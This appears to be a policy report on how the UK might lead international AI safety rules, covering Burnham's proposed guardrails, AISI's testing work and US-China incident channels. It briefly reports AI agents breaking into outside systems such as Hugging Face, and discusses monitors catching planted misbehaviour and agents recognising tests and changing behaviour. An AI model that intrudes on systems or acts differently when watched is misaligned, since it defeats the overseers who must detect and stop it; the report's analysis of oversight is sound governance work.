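But British negotiators could also quote the principles, which allow new regulation for "novel considerations" that existing law can't adequately address. AI agents that help to build their successors are a fairly good example. The principles also favour standards, including international ones, that specify results instead of techniques. The ministers recognised the value of reducing duplicated testing, although they had in mind using AI to compare countries' standards. If the UK presented common test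 methods as a way to save developers money, it could claim to be carrying out what the G20 agreed in North Carolina. It would be much harder to claim this for a limit on which models a company may build.

### Which guardrails a government could check

A promise is precise enough to check if two people who disagree about AI policy would agree, from the same records, on whether a developer had kept it. The second and third guardrails are the most likely to pass this test.

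Incident reporting would be checkable only if the Compact specified what counts as an incident, when the reporting period starts, how long it lasts and who receives the report. The Compact could require a developer to tell its home government within 72 hours of discovering that one of its models had entered an outside computer system without permission, and require that government to tell the country where the system was. Under that rule, the Hugging Face breach and the access to Australia's health database would both count, without anyone having to show that a person was hurt. A checker could compare the date in the developer's logs with the date of the report. The system's owner would often have its own evidence of when the intrusion happened, which would make a late report harder to hide.

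Reports miss incidents that nobody discovers or that a developer decides not to recognise, so a low count could mean that a company is careful or that it isn't reporting. The Compact would need somebody to examine a random sample of logs, and governments would then be agreeing to delegate this checking as well as to precise rules.

Independent checks can be made precise in a similar way. A clause might cover every model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, the threshold already used in California and New York, and require the developer to give an outside evaluator access at least 20 working days before release. Given AISI's worries about the development stage, the clause could also require access before a company lets the model do its own research unsupervised. Compliance with both requirements could be checked by comparing dates. Whether the evaluator had enough access is more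 a matter of judgement, but the clause could list the minimum, such as a version of the model without its safeguards.

It would also have to specify who counts as independent. In September, the White House asked American companies to withhold their models from AISI until US agencies had reviewed them. Those agencies were arguably independent of the companies, so a loosely worded third guardrail would have permitted this. A stricter one would give evaluators from other countries a right of access, which Washington would be much less likely to accept.

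The first guardrail needs to be split in two. If AISI is right that there is no known method for ensuring that a model always does what people want, no one can certify that it will. But evaluators can check, at least partly, whether people can tell when a model is going wrong and can stop it.

An evaluator could plant examples of misbehaviour among the agents' ordinary work and count how many the developer's monitoring catches. If the monitoring caught all of 300 planted cases, the evaluator could be about 95% confident that it misses no more than 1% of cases like those. Even that might not be good enough. If one in 1,000 of Anthropic's 30,000 agents did something seriously unauthorised each day, a monitor that missed 1% of those 30 daily events would let about two through every week. Planted cases may also be easier to spot than real ones, especially if an agent recognises the test and changes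 its behaviour.

The evaluator could run a drill and time how long the developer takes to halt every running copy of a model. This would work for models on a company's own servers, but not for stolen weights or open-weight models, because nobody knows where all the copies are.

The fourth guardrail would be the hardest to check. A survey can measure whether people feel confident about AI, but they may be confident in something unsafe or worried about something harmless. The part about bad actors could become a test of how long skilled attackers need to get past a model's safeguards. The rest is better left as a statement of purpose, which has little downside and may help attract members that care more about development than about frontier risks.

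The UK would probably do best to divide the text in the same way. It could ask all members to support the four guardrails in general terms and invite willing members to sign an annex with exact definitions and deadlines, much as the Bletchley summit combined a broad declaration with a narrower plan for testing. The Call's signatories would be obvious candidates to sign it. If neither the United States nor China signed, the annex would not bind the governments with the most authority over the leading developers, but the signatories could still require its reports and tests from any company that wanted to sell to their public services.

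## Soft influence and how to tell whether it exists

The UK can't compel other governments to sign such an annex, and it has little to pay them with. It would have to rely on soft influence, which means changing what others do through expertise, example, convening or persuasion, without threats or payment.

The political scientist Joseph Nye introduced the term "soft power" in 1990 for a country's ability to get what it wants through attraction, and later expanded the definition to include persuasion and setting the agenda. He thought soft power came mainly from a country's culture, its political values, and its foreign policies when others saw them as legitimate. He also distinguished having these resources from getting results with them. AISI's 100 technical staff are a resource, but the UK has influence only if another government does something different because of them.

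Suppose Norway's testers adopt a British hacking test. If they adopt it because AISI's results convinced them that the test finds more flaws, the UK has soft influence. If Norwegian software companies asked for the test because their British customers insist on it, the cause is market pressure. If the UK gave Norway computing time in return, that was a trade, and if it threatened to stop sharing warnings, that was coercion. If a Norwegian minister praises the test in a speech but nobody in Oslo runs it, the UK has gained only visibility.

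In practice, soft influence is usually mixed with material incentives. The 2024 agreement with Canada offered British computing power as well as expertise, so both could contribute to a Canadian decision to use British methods. One way to separate their effects is to ask whether Canada would still want the methods if it could get the computing power elsewhere.

### Three tests of influence

The first question is whether the partner would have acted differently without the leader. If Norway was already writing an almost identical test, the UK may have saved it some work but changed little else. Nobody can observe what Norway would have done, so the evidence has to come from its earlier plans, from officials' accounts, or from similar countries that had no contact with the UK.

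The second criterion is whether the effect lasts after the leading state turns its attention elsewhere. If a partner runs the British test while British officials are visiting but drops it a year later, it adopted the test mostly out of politeness.

The third test is whether the partner accepts a burden, such as spending money or staff time, arguing with a domestic industry or giving up a method of its own. This matters because governments will sign almost anything that places no burden on them.

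Only the first test is about cause. Norway might spend heavily for ten years on a safety test that it would have adopted anyway. Persistence and cost help show how strong the influence is, once there is some reason to think it exists. A low cost doesn't rule influence out, since a good free tool can change a partner's work.

### Why policies spread

*The International Diffusion of Liberalism*, a 2006 article by Beth Simmons, Frank Dobbin and Geoffrey Garrett, describes four ways a policy can spread from one country to others.

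| Mechanism | Why a government copies | Likely sign |
|---|---|---|
| Learning | It sees evidence that the policy works elsewhere | It studies the results and copies the parts that worked |
| Emulation | It wants to do what respected countries do | It copies the name and form quickly, with little evidence of results |
| Competition | It fears losing business to countries that have the policy | It moves soon after its economic rivals |
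| Coercion | A stronger government or organisation applies threats or conditions | It moves under pressure and may stop when the pressure does |

Learning and emulation can both be soft influence. Competition is close to market pressure. The three scholars' broad idea of coercion included loan conditions, so coercion in their sense also covers some kinds of payment. For AI safety, learning is much better than emulation, because a country that copies a test for its prestige may not notice when the test stops working.

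Policies can also spread without any influence. The sociologist Max Weber gave the example of people in a street who all open their umbrellas when it starts to rain, in response to the rain and not to one another. Similarly, ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and Mythos in April 2026 each gave many governments a reason to think about AI testing at the same time.

A comparison group helps to separate AISI's influence from what countries would have done anyway. Suppose AISI works closely with ten countries and six of them set up a testing institute, while three out of ten similar countries that never dealt with AISI do the same. The comparison suggests that about three of the six would have set one up anyway, so the UK could claim credit for about three institutes rather than six. Even three may be too many if AISI chose its partners because they were already interested in testing AI, since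 they would then have been more likely than the others to set up institutes without British help.

### What other countries copied from AISI

The spread of AI safety institutes is the most visible sign of possible British influence. Rachovitsa's *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* lists seven that followed AISI, none of which was an exact copy.

| Country | Launched or announced | Main difference from AISI |
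|---|---|---|
| United States | November 2023 | Part of a standards agency, so it also wrote guidance for industry |
| Japan | February 2024 | Based in an existing IT agency and working with several ministries |
| Singapore | May 2024 | An existing university research centre took on the role |
| Canada | November 2024 | Runs much of its research through existing research organisations |
| South Korea | November 2024 | Part of a government-funded electronics research institute |
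| France | January 2025 | Coordinates existing agencies, with no new legal body |
| India | January 2025 | A network of universities and other research partners |

The American institute came too early to be a simple copy. Washington announced it six days after Rishi Sunak said that the UK would found one, which is too little time to design an institute. The two countries were probably responding to the same developments, although the Americans may have borrowed the name.

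British influence is more plausible for the later institutes. Their governments had seen AISI at work, most of them used the same unusual name, and the Seoul summit in May 2024 had encouraged countries to create such bodies. But they mostly did not copy AISI's distinctive feature, a large team inside government that tests unreleased models itself. Rachovitsa calls AISI the only well-resourced institute of the group, and credits only the American and Singaporean institutes with following its success in getting access to developers. Adopting AISI's name but little of its approach looks like emulation, though it could also be sensible learning, because a country with no frontier developer and a small budget may get more from coordinating its universities than from trying to build a team like AISI's.

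The institutes do fairly well on persistence. After the UK dropped "safety" from AISI's name in February 2025, the director of South Korea's institute said that "safety risks don't suddenly disappear". Rachovitsa also reports that the other members rejected a British and American proposal to rename the Network, though it did take a new name without "safety" at the end of that year. In 2026 Australia was setting up an AI Safety Institute and Germany decided to create an AI Safety and Security Institute. Other countries were still adopting the idea Britain had promoted in 2023 after Britain had lost its enthusiasm for the word "safety". Britain also no longer controlled the idea, since its partners were defending the earlier version against British changes.

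The evidence of UK influence is weakest on cost. Canada set aside C$50 million over five years, an average of C$10 million a year, which is less than a tenth of AISI's current annual budget. France avoided creating a new body. Founding an institute also doesn't oblige a government to restrict anyone. The spread of institutes is therefore decent evidence that the UK influenced how governments organise their expertise, but very little evidence that it influenced their rules.

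### Free software

AISI made Inspect, its testing software, open source in May 2024. Evaluators use it to set up multi-step tests, run them on different models, score the results and keep detailed logs. A companion collection provides more than 200 ready-made tests. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook* reports more than 240 contributors to Inspect's main code.

The number of contributors mostly measures visibility. The experience of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, is better evidence of influence. Apollo had its own testing framework but gave it up after trying Inspect for three months, and it now builds all its new evaluations on the British software. It cited features that "would take us months to build ourselves", including secure environments for testing agents. Apollo would probably have kept its own framework if Inspect hadn't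 existed, and it went to the trouble of switching. METR, the American non-profit, has built a cloud platform on top of Inspect and contributes to the code.

Apollo and METR aren't governments. AISI has said that other government institutions use Inspect, but it didn't name them. The American institute did adapt its hacking challenges to Inspect in 2024, and members of the Network, who could have chosen another tool, used it for their joint hacking tests in early 2025.

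Inspect would also survive a change in UK policy, because anyone can keep using and improving the code if AISI loses interest. But this openness limits what the UK gains, because an American agency could adapt the code to its own preferences and distribute that version to other institutes without the UK having any say.

Sharing Inspect doesn't commit governments to the same danger threshold, but the ready-made tests may still influence what they look for. A new institute with five staff is likely to start with tests that somebody else has chosen, and if those tests miss a danger, the institute may miss it too.

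The Engineering Playbook extends this approach from software to the rest of a testing institute. It explains how to run evaluations, contain untrusted code, manage access to developers' models, give researchers a place to work, and run the largest open-weight models on supercomputers. AISI suggests organisations could use it for "building their own AISI". A new institute could save months by using it, although the announcement names users of Inspect but none of the Playbook. The Playbook would clearly have succeeded if an institute that had never signed an agreement with the UK used it to build its systems and was still using them after British advisers had left.

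### The Mythos evaluation

The best-known work of the AI Security Institute (AISI) is its April 2026 test of Anthropic's Mythos model. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model succeeded on 73% of expert-level hacking challenges. No model had completed any challenge at that level before April 2025. Mythos was also the first model to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI estimated that the attack would take a person 20 hours.

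AISI cautioned that it couldn't say whether Mythos would succeed against a well-defended system, because the simulated network had no defenders and the model wasn't penalised for setting off alarms. Three successes in ten is also a rough measure, since the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that a newer version succeeded six times in ten the following month and completed a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete.

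Other governments could have read Anthropic's own account of the model, but Anthropic had an interest in how powerful it seemed, while AISI had no product to sell. Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes that AISI had also run the same hacking tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos directly with earlier models. A government that started testing in April 2026 could have measured Mythos but not shown how quickly models were improving.

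The foreign interest that Liz Kendall described after the evaluation passes none of the three tests on its own. She was promoting AISI to reporters, and according to Reuters she also said that working with other middle powers shouldn't weaken the UK's relationship with the United States. The agreements that followed are somewhat better evidence, but the governments that signed them might have looked for help even if AISI had never tested Mythos. A foreign government citing an AISI finding as its reason for rebuilding its cyber defences would be much stronger evidence.

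### The Paris refusal

A country's expertise has less influence when its partners doubt that it will keep to its own position. Critics raised this doubt about the UK in February 2025, when it declined to sign the statement from the Paris AI summit. Law Gazette counted 60 national governments among the signatories, including China's, and noted that the UK and the US had both refused, "apparently for contrary reasons".

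The American vice-president, JD Vance, wanted "pro-growth AI policies" to take priority over safety, according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The British government complained that the statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and avoided harder questions about national security. BusinessCloud reported that a Number 10 spokesperson denied the UK was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US". In a letter that July to a member of the House of Lords, the minister Twycross (2025) repeated the explanation and added that the UK had agreed with much of the text and had signed other agreements on sustainability and cyber security at the summit.

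The fact-checking charity Full Fact thought the refusal risked undercutting the UK's "hard-won credibility" on safe and trustworthy AI (*UK's failure to sign AI Action statement undermines credibility*, 2025). Rachovitsa sees it as part of a wider shift in which the UK aligned itself with new American priorities.

The UK government's explanation was reasonable in itself, because the Paris statement was vague. It is harder to reconcile with the UK's decision a year later to sign the New Delhi declaration, whose safety promises were, if anything, vaguer. The United States signed that declaration too, and the two countries have made the same choice on seven of the main AI texts since 2023. Both joined the declarations from Bletchley, Seoul and New Delhi, the Council of Europe's treaty and the G20's Chapel Hill statement, and both stayed out of the Paris statement and the Call for Control that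 Finland and Norway led.

This pattern would fit American influence over the UK, but the three tests apply here too. Several of the texts are weak evidence because nearly every government taking part signed them. The two refusals are stronger evidence, though the UK and the US may have had separate reasons for each. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, offered a plausible reason for the second refusal. He argued that AISI's special access to American models was partly why the government would want to stay "in lock step" with Washington, but he still thought the UK should sign the Call, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

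### From safety to security

Three days after the Paris summit ended, Peter Kyle renamed AISI. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* also announced a team that would work with the Home Office to study criminal misuse. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* quotes Kyle's promise that the institute's work "won't change". However, GovInsider's *UK pivots from preventive to defensive stance with rebranded AI institute* reports that the government said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

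Rachovitsa thinks much more than the name changed. She found that AISI had removed phrases such as "unequal outcomes" from its public materials and replaced "societal impacts" with "societal resilience". She concluded that the British and American institutes now dealt only with security, meaning threats from outsiders, and had given up the wider study of harm from AI systems themselves.

Later events have weakened the second half of that conclusion. AISI's letter to Burnham in November 2026 was mostly about people losing control of AI that builds its own successors, which is as much a safety problem as any. Her criticism is stronger on bias and discrimination. A government mainly worried about unfair hiring software now has less reason to look to AISI, and one that copied the broader institute in 2024 saw AISI narrow its work only 15 months after its founding.

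Partners' actions since AISI was renamed show little sign of damage to Britain's reputation. Four new partners have announced cooperation with the UK since then, and Canada has renewed its agreement. These partners presumably wanted AISI's testing skill and cared little about its name. But the agreements required little of them, so we can't tell from these whether the same governments would follow the UK on something more demanding.

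### International principles or a domestic law

The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the House of Commons' committees, questioned Burnham about AI on 30 November 2026. He indicated that common international principles should come before further national legislation, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He hopes to agree the Manchester Compact in November 2027, though he accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards sooner. The government has set no timetable for an AI bill.

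Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights had called for an AI bill in September. It wants legislation that covers the whole life of an AI system and every company involved in supplying it, with a single regulator to enforce the rules. Its chair, Alex Sobel, thinks no country yet has an approach "fit for purpose" (Joint Committee on Human Rights, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026). Sobel has also proposed a separate bill to ban superintelligence, which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Burnham to support. The government rejected that approach (Stan, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, 2026).

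The government emphasised the role of existing regulators in its reply to the human rights committee on 20 November. UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a written answer to the Lords, had already given the government's reasoning, which is that existing regulators deal with most AI systems at the point of use. This approach works reasonably well for a diagnostic tool in a hospital, but badly for a model that attacks outside computers while its developer is still testing it, because nobody is using the model yet.

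The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, offered a bolder defence at Labour's party conference. He suggested that the UK had in effect already banned superintelligence, because it lacked the energy and data centres to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model. He therefore saw no need to "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". John Buyers, a technology lawyer, said Narayan was overstating the law (Breese, 2026, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*). A developer that trains on unlicensed material in the UK risks a civil lawsuit from the owners, but it may train freely on material it owns or licenses, however dangerous the resulting model. Copyright law also doesn't stop models trained in California from being used in Britain. A few days earlier, Narayan (2026) had been more cautious, promising in a letter to the Commons business committee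 to keep "the full range of potential interventions under consideration".

### Leading on rules that the UK has not adopted

The argument that a state can't lead on rules it hasn't adopted follows from how policies spread. A government that wants to learn from British rules needs to see their results, and there are none until the UK adopts some. A government that emulates respected countries will copy what they do more readily than what they recommend. A partner may also wonder why it should impose costs on its own companies when the UK has avoided imposing them on any.

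Burnham's guardrails are open to this criticism. Two of them call for prompt incident reporting and independent checks, both among the gaps that the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found in the UK's own framework. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told Burnham that the guardrails echoed its report (Byrne (2026), in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*). If so, the UK could begin by adopting the guardrails itself.

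Britain's own record shows that the argument does not always hold. Its code for connected products became a European Standard four years before the matching British law took effect, and its code on AI security became one with no British law behind it. Inspect also spread without a law. People can judge software or a test method by using it, but nobody can tell whether a legal duty works, or how much it costs, until some country has enforced it.

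The reply is that restraint at home makes the UK an acceptable broker. The EU has its AI Act to defend in any negotiation, whereas the UK has no such law and can more easily borrow from both EU and Californian rules. Burnham told the Liaison Committee that the UK had no "monopoly on the wisdom" and no approach that everyone must adopt (Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026)). That modesty may matter in Washington. On the day Burnham offered the UN an "honest broker", President Trump told the same meeting that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". A strict British law would fall mainly on American companies and give him an easy reason to dismiss the Compact as a British scheme.

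This reply is better at explaining how the UK could get an agreement than how it would lead. A broker helps others find terms they can accept, while a leading state wants them to accept its own. The UK is trying to do both, since AISI will supply draft standards for negotiations that British ministers will chair. The UK's closeness to Washington may also make it look less neutral to the governments that signed the Call. Hits Radio reports that the government has threatened developers with legislation if they don't give it full visibility of new models. Developers have less reason to take that threat seriously if they know international principles come first.

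A narrow law would avoid much of the conflict. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends a frontier AI bill that leaves thresholds, tests and reporting formats to a competent authority, and says the UK should use the bill to promote international alignment. Parliament could now require developers to report serious incidents and give AISI access, then let ministers adjust the details to match whatever the G20 agrees. It could also follow California in accepting reports made under an equivalent law, and extend this to foreign laws. The UK would then have enforcement experience to show its partners, and would have accepted some disadvantage for its own principles, without having to defend a fixed text word for word.

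Waiting for an agreement in November 2027 would also leave ministers about 20 months to draft a bill, consult on it and pass it, because the current Parliament must dissolve by July 2029.

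## When several powers want to lead

While the UK works towards an agreement in November 2027, the United States and China are recruiting partners of their own. The political scientist Daniel Drezner studied this kind of contest in his 2007 book *All Politics Is Global* and argued that global regulation works when the great powers agree on it and seldom works otherwise. He defined great powers as governments with very large home markets that outsiders can't easily disrupt, and at the time counted only the US and the EU.

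Drezner sorted standards by whether the great powers agreed with one another and whether they agreed with other states.

| | Great powers and other states mostly agree | Great powers and other states disagree |
|---|---|---|
| **Great powers agree with one another** | Harmonised standards | Club standards |
| **Great powers disagree with one another** | Rival standards | Sham standards |

The internet's technical protocols are harmonised standards, because almost everyone wanted computers to connect. Club standards appear when the great powers agree but others object. The great powers write the rules in a small forum and then press everyone else to comply, as rich countries did with rules against money laundering.

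The US and the EU backed rival standards for genetically modified food. The US treated most modified crops much like ordinary ones, the EU was far more cautious, and each sought allies in whichever international forum suited it. When the great powers disagree both with one another and with everyone else, the result is sham standards, which governments sign but don't enforce, letting everyone claim to have an agreement.

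### Where AI standards fit

Judged by market size, the great powers in AI are the US, China and the EU. The UK isn't one of them.

Advice on running automated tests is close to a harmonised standard, because the American, European and smaller institutes in the Network have agreed on it. But China isn't a member, so the agreement covers only two of the three great powers. The three powers have rival standards for developers' duties. The EU imposes duties by law, the US government prefers voluntary commitments, and China has its own binding rules, including registration and labelling requirements for services that generate content.

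The declarations from Bletchley Park and New Delhi come closest to being sham standards. The US and China signed both, but nobody can enforce either. The label is a little harsh on Bletchley, which also led to a useful scientific report.

The Call for Control is harder to classify, because the European Commission was the only signatory with a very large market behind it. On Drezner's theory, it will have little effect unless a great power turns it into rules. The UK's whole strategy looks just as unpromising on this theory, because it depends on a middle power writing terms that the great powers then accept.

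The theory should not be applied too strictly, for two reasons. First, it measures power mainly by markets, but Washington interrupted AISI's access to new models in September 2026 simply by asking two American companies to wait. The EU's market is of similar importance, but the EU has no such hold over the leading developers. Second, the typology describes interests at one moment, and an accident can change them. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in April 1986, governments took only five months to adopt a convention on warning other countries about such accidents.

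Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) describe AI governance as a weak "regime complex", meaning a set of overlapping institutions with nobody in overall charge. They think strengthening those institutions is the most realistic course, because rivalry between states makes anything more ambitious unlikely. In September 2026 the Center on International Cooperation saw governance moving forward on three scales at once: coalitions of like-minded states, a narrow deal between the US and China, and the UN's universal processes. The UK has some part in the coalitions and the UN processes, but none in the deal between the US and China, which host the leading developers.

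### What the United States offers

The US mainly offers technology. An executive order of July 2025 created the American AI Exports Program, which invites groups of companies to propose complete packages of chips, models, security measures and applications for foreign buyers. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. The programme works through commercial contracts, so its influence depends on which packages foreign buyers install. Since each package has to include security measures, a buyer could end up with American methods for securing AI without comparing them with British ones.

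The United States also signed broad technology agreements with the UK, Japan and South Korea in the autumn of 2025. It later suspended the British agreement, which was only partly back in operation a year after it was signed.

Pax Silica, a US-led initiative on AI supply chains, has attracted more countries. It covers critical minerals, semiconductors, computing power, infrastructure and models. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* counts 24 signatories, including Japan, South Korea and the EU. The EU joined in late June 2026, after France at first opposed taking part. Brookings concludes that countries that have not built a framework of their own still align with Washington by default, despite growing distrust of it.

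The American government is much less willing to accept common rules. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said Washington would press G20 members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Three weeks later, Michael Kratsios warned the UN Security Council against "global governance". In Shenzhen in November, President Trump repeated his opposition to global AI rules.

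These statements leave some room for the Manchester Compact. They rule out an international inspectorate, and probably a new secretariat, but not a common test run by existing national institutes. The US has agreed to such work in the Network. It has also made an agreement with China on AI incidents, so it seems to object to global institutions more than to international commitments in general.

American companies are also encouraging Washington to lead. In June 2026 the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set rules and standards for AI, as PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports. The UK could probably join such a coalition and contribute test methods, but Washington would chair it.

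### What China offers

China's offer emphasises membership and training more. Its non-binding Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 supports the UN as the main forum and calls for technical standards through bodies such as ISO and the International Telecommunication Union. On the day China published the plan, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, and China offered Shanghai as its headquarters.

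A smaller country's interest in such an organisation should depend on whether votes are equal, who pays for the staff, and whether members can see safety tests of Chinese models. If China alone supplied the money and drafted the standards, equal votes would give other members little influence.

China has also courted developing countries through training. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted a Chinese resolution on helping countries build AI capacity, with more than 140 co-sponsors. That September, China promised to hold ten training workshops for developing countries by the end of 2025. A ministry that kept using Chinese methods after its staff came home would be a better sign of influence than the number of workshops held. Many of the best Chinese models are also free to download, which may do more for Chinese influence than the workshops.

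The British offer partly avoids this contest. A Kenyan hospital could run a Chinese model on American chips and test it with Inspect, which isn't tied to one country's models. A partner can therefore accept British methods without choosing a side, as long as neither big supplier insists on its own tests. But the UK also provides the cheapest part of the system. If Washington or Beijing attached a testing method to a large loan, AISI would find it hard to compete on quality alone.

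### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The most important AI agreement of 2026 between the US and China began in trade talks. Their economic teams met in New York in September, and Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Officials discussed sharing information about AI risks and giving early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*.

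President Xi Jinping then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and at the end each government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a separate channel for communicating about incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both texts, which are nearly identical. In the American text, the dialogue is for exchanging views on "risks and benefits related to SI", and the next exchange would occur "by November 2026". The Chinese text has "AI" and "in November" instead. Both refer to the "next" exchange, so the governments presumably regarded the New York talks as the first.

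CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". The Chinese text doesn't use it. The difference is harmless if the two sides' terms refer to the same technology, but it could matter if one side later argued that the agreement didn't cover an incident with an ordinary model.

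The texts omit almost everything a duty officer would need to know. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, and that the threshold for sending one was unclear.

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July shows why these details matter. The US might have warned China because Chinese models are on the platform, or kept quiet because the company attacked was American and the investigation was still under way. Either decision would be consistent with the September texts. Open-weight models add another difficulty. If someone in Brazil modified a Chinese model and used it to attack a bank in Chicago, Beijing might not know about the attack and might no longer consider the model Chinese.

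A channel also works only if someone answers. In February 2023, after the US shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had lines for such calls. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before a crisis. That seems right, because an official who already knows the caller is more likely to believe an odd technical warning.

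### What happened in November

Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, gave the fullest account of the dialogue's purpose in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said it would cover how to assess advanced models before deployment and keep them under human oversight, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). He expected the channel to carry rapid warnings about serious incidents.

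Bessent's list largely overlaps with three of Burnham's four guardrails. The US may reject a global agreement on testing, incident reports and human control while discussing all three with China. The two countries could then write what Drezner calls a club standard and present it to everyone else, including the UK.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Xi urged the two countries to address AI's security risks together and keep the technology under human control (EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026)). Bessent said the next day that both leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). This would go further than the November 2024 understanding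 between Xi and President Biden, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the leaders agreed to set "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into a definition. A financial news site's summary is weak evidence for such an important agreement, and the governments have committed to little until they say what the minimum is.

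AI was on the leaders' agenda in November, the month they had promised. It's less clear whether the separate AI dialogue met, or whether the governments counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. The reported results don't include a decision on who would staff the channel or what would trigger an alert.

The wider relationship is also unsteady. The US tightened restrictions on exporting advanced AI chips to China just before the meeting, and *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists chips and export controls among the unresolved disputes. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) thought the new restrictions would test the détente. An emergency channel should ideally survive such disputes, but China has stopped answering before.

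### A coalition first, or the great powers first

British policy analysts disagree about how the UK should respond to these rivals. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (October 2026) favours a British effort to advance cooperation among middle powers. Krasodomski, writing for the same think tank in December, thinks the UK can lead on guardrails but needs the US and China. The two positions can be combined, but they differ on where ministers should spend their time.

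One reason to start with a coalition is that a small group can agree on more precise terms than the whole G20. It also doesn't have to wait for the United States and China, whose relationship changes from month to month. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes Burnham's plan as a "coalition of the willing" that still has to deal with American reservations and Chinese ambitions.

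Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock* (2026) makes the main argument against putting the great powers first. It argues that the US and China both put national advantage ahead of cooperation, which makes coordination "close to impossible" at present. It recommends that governments and companies prepare for an AI crisis and plan how to use its aftermath to reach agreement. On this view, the UK could spend all of 2027 seeking terms that Washington and Beijing would both sign, and get only a sham standard.

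The September agreement counts somewhat against this pessimism. Six months after Chatham House published the paper, the US and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. But they did so after agents had broken into outside computer systems, which fits the paper's view that crises lead to action. The two countries also left the difficult terms open.

Critics of the coalition doubt that middle powers have enough in common. Shidore's *Can Middle Powers Gel?* (2026) finds multiple barriers to such a grouping. AI provides some clear examples. France and Germany are bound by EU law, Japan and South Korea rely on American protection, and India wants cheap access to models more than it wants new limits on them. Even France and its EU partners, which share a market and a parliament, have disagreed over Pax Silica.

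National AI programmes may also compete with a coalition for money. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) discusses "sovereign AI" strategies, in which a country tries to influence, develop and deploy AI in line with its own interests. A government that has just paid for a national data centre may have little money left for a shared testing programme in London.

The more basic objection is that the leading developers are American and Chinese. *Britain can't ban its way to AI power* (Dacombe, 2026) describes AISI's access to unreleased models as "patronage" that depends on the companies and perhaps on the US government. When AISI wasn't offered Mythos 5.1 in September, an agreement with Canada or Norway could not have helped, because neither country had more authority over Anthropic than the UK did.

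### What a coalition could do by itself

Members could begin with procurement, since they don't need Washington's permission to decide what they buy. They could agree to buy AI systems only from developers that have given a member's institute early access and reported serious incidents. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* recommends shared procurement, standards and verification to help middle powers overcome their lack of scale. A common list of requirements would also spare small governments from writing their own.

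Shared testing could start just as quickly. Members could divide up languages and types of danger, and test any model on sale or free to download. This would work for Chinese open-weight models as well as American ones, and no developer could refuse. Cavanaugh and Camilleri think AISI has a chance to prove its value beyond its relationships with frontier companies, and shared testing would be a good way to do it. However, the results would come after release, which is too late if an open-weight model turns out to be dangerous, because people will already have copies.

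Market access would be a coalition's strongest lever. Suppose a rule requiring early access costs a developer £900 million a year in delays and extra staff, and the developer earns £250 million a year in each of eight similar countries, including the UK. If the UK adopted the rule alone, the developer would leave. If all eight adopted it, leaving would cost the developer £2 billion a year, so it would comply. It would still comply if four countries dropped out, because it would earn £1 billion in the other four. If a fifth dropped out, that would fall to £750 million, and leaving would be cheaper than complying.

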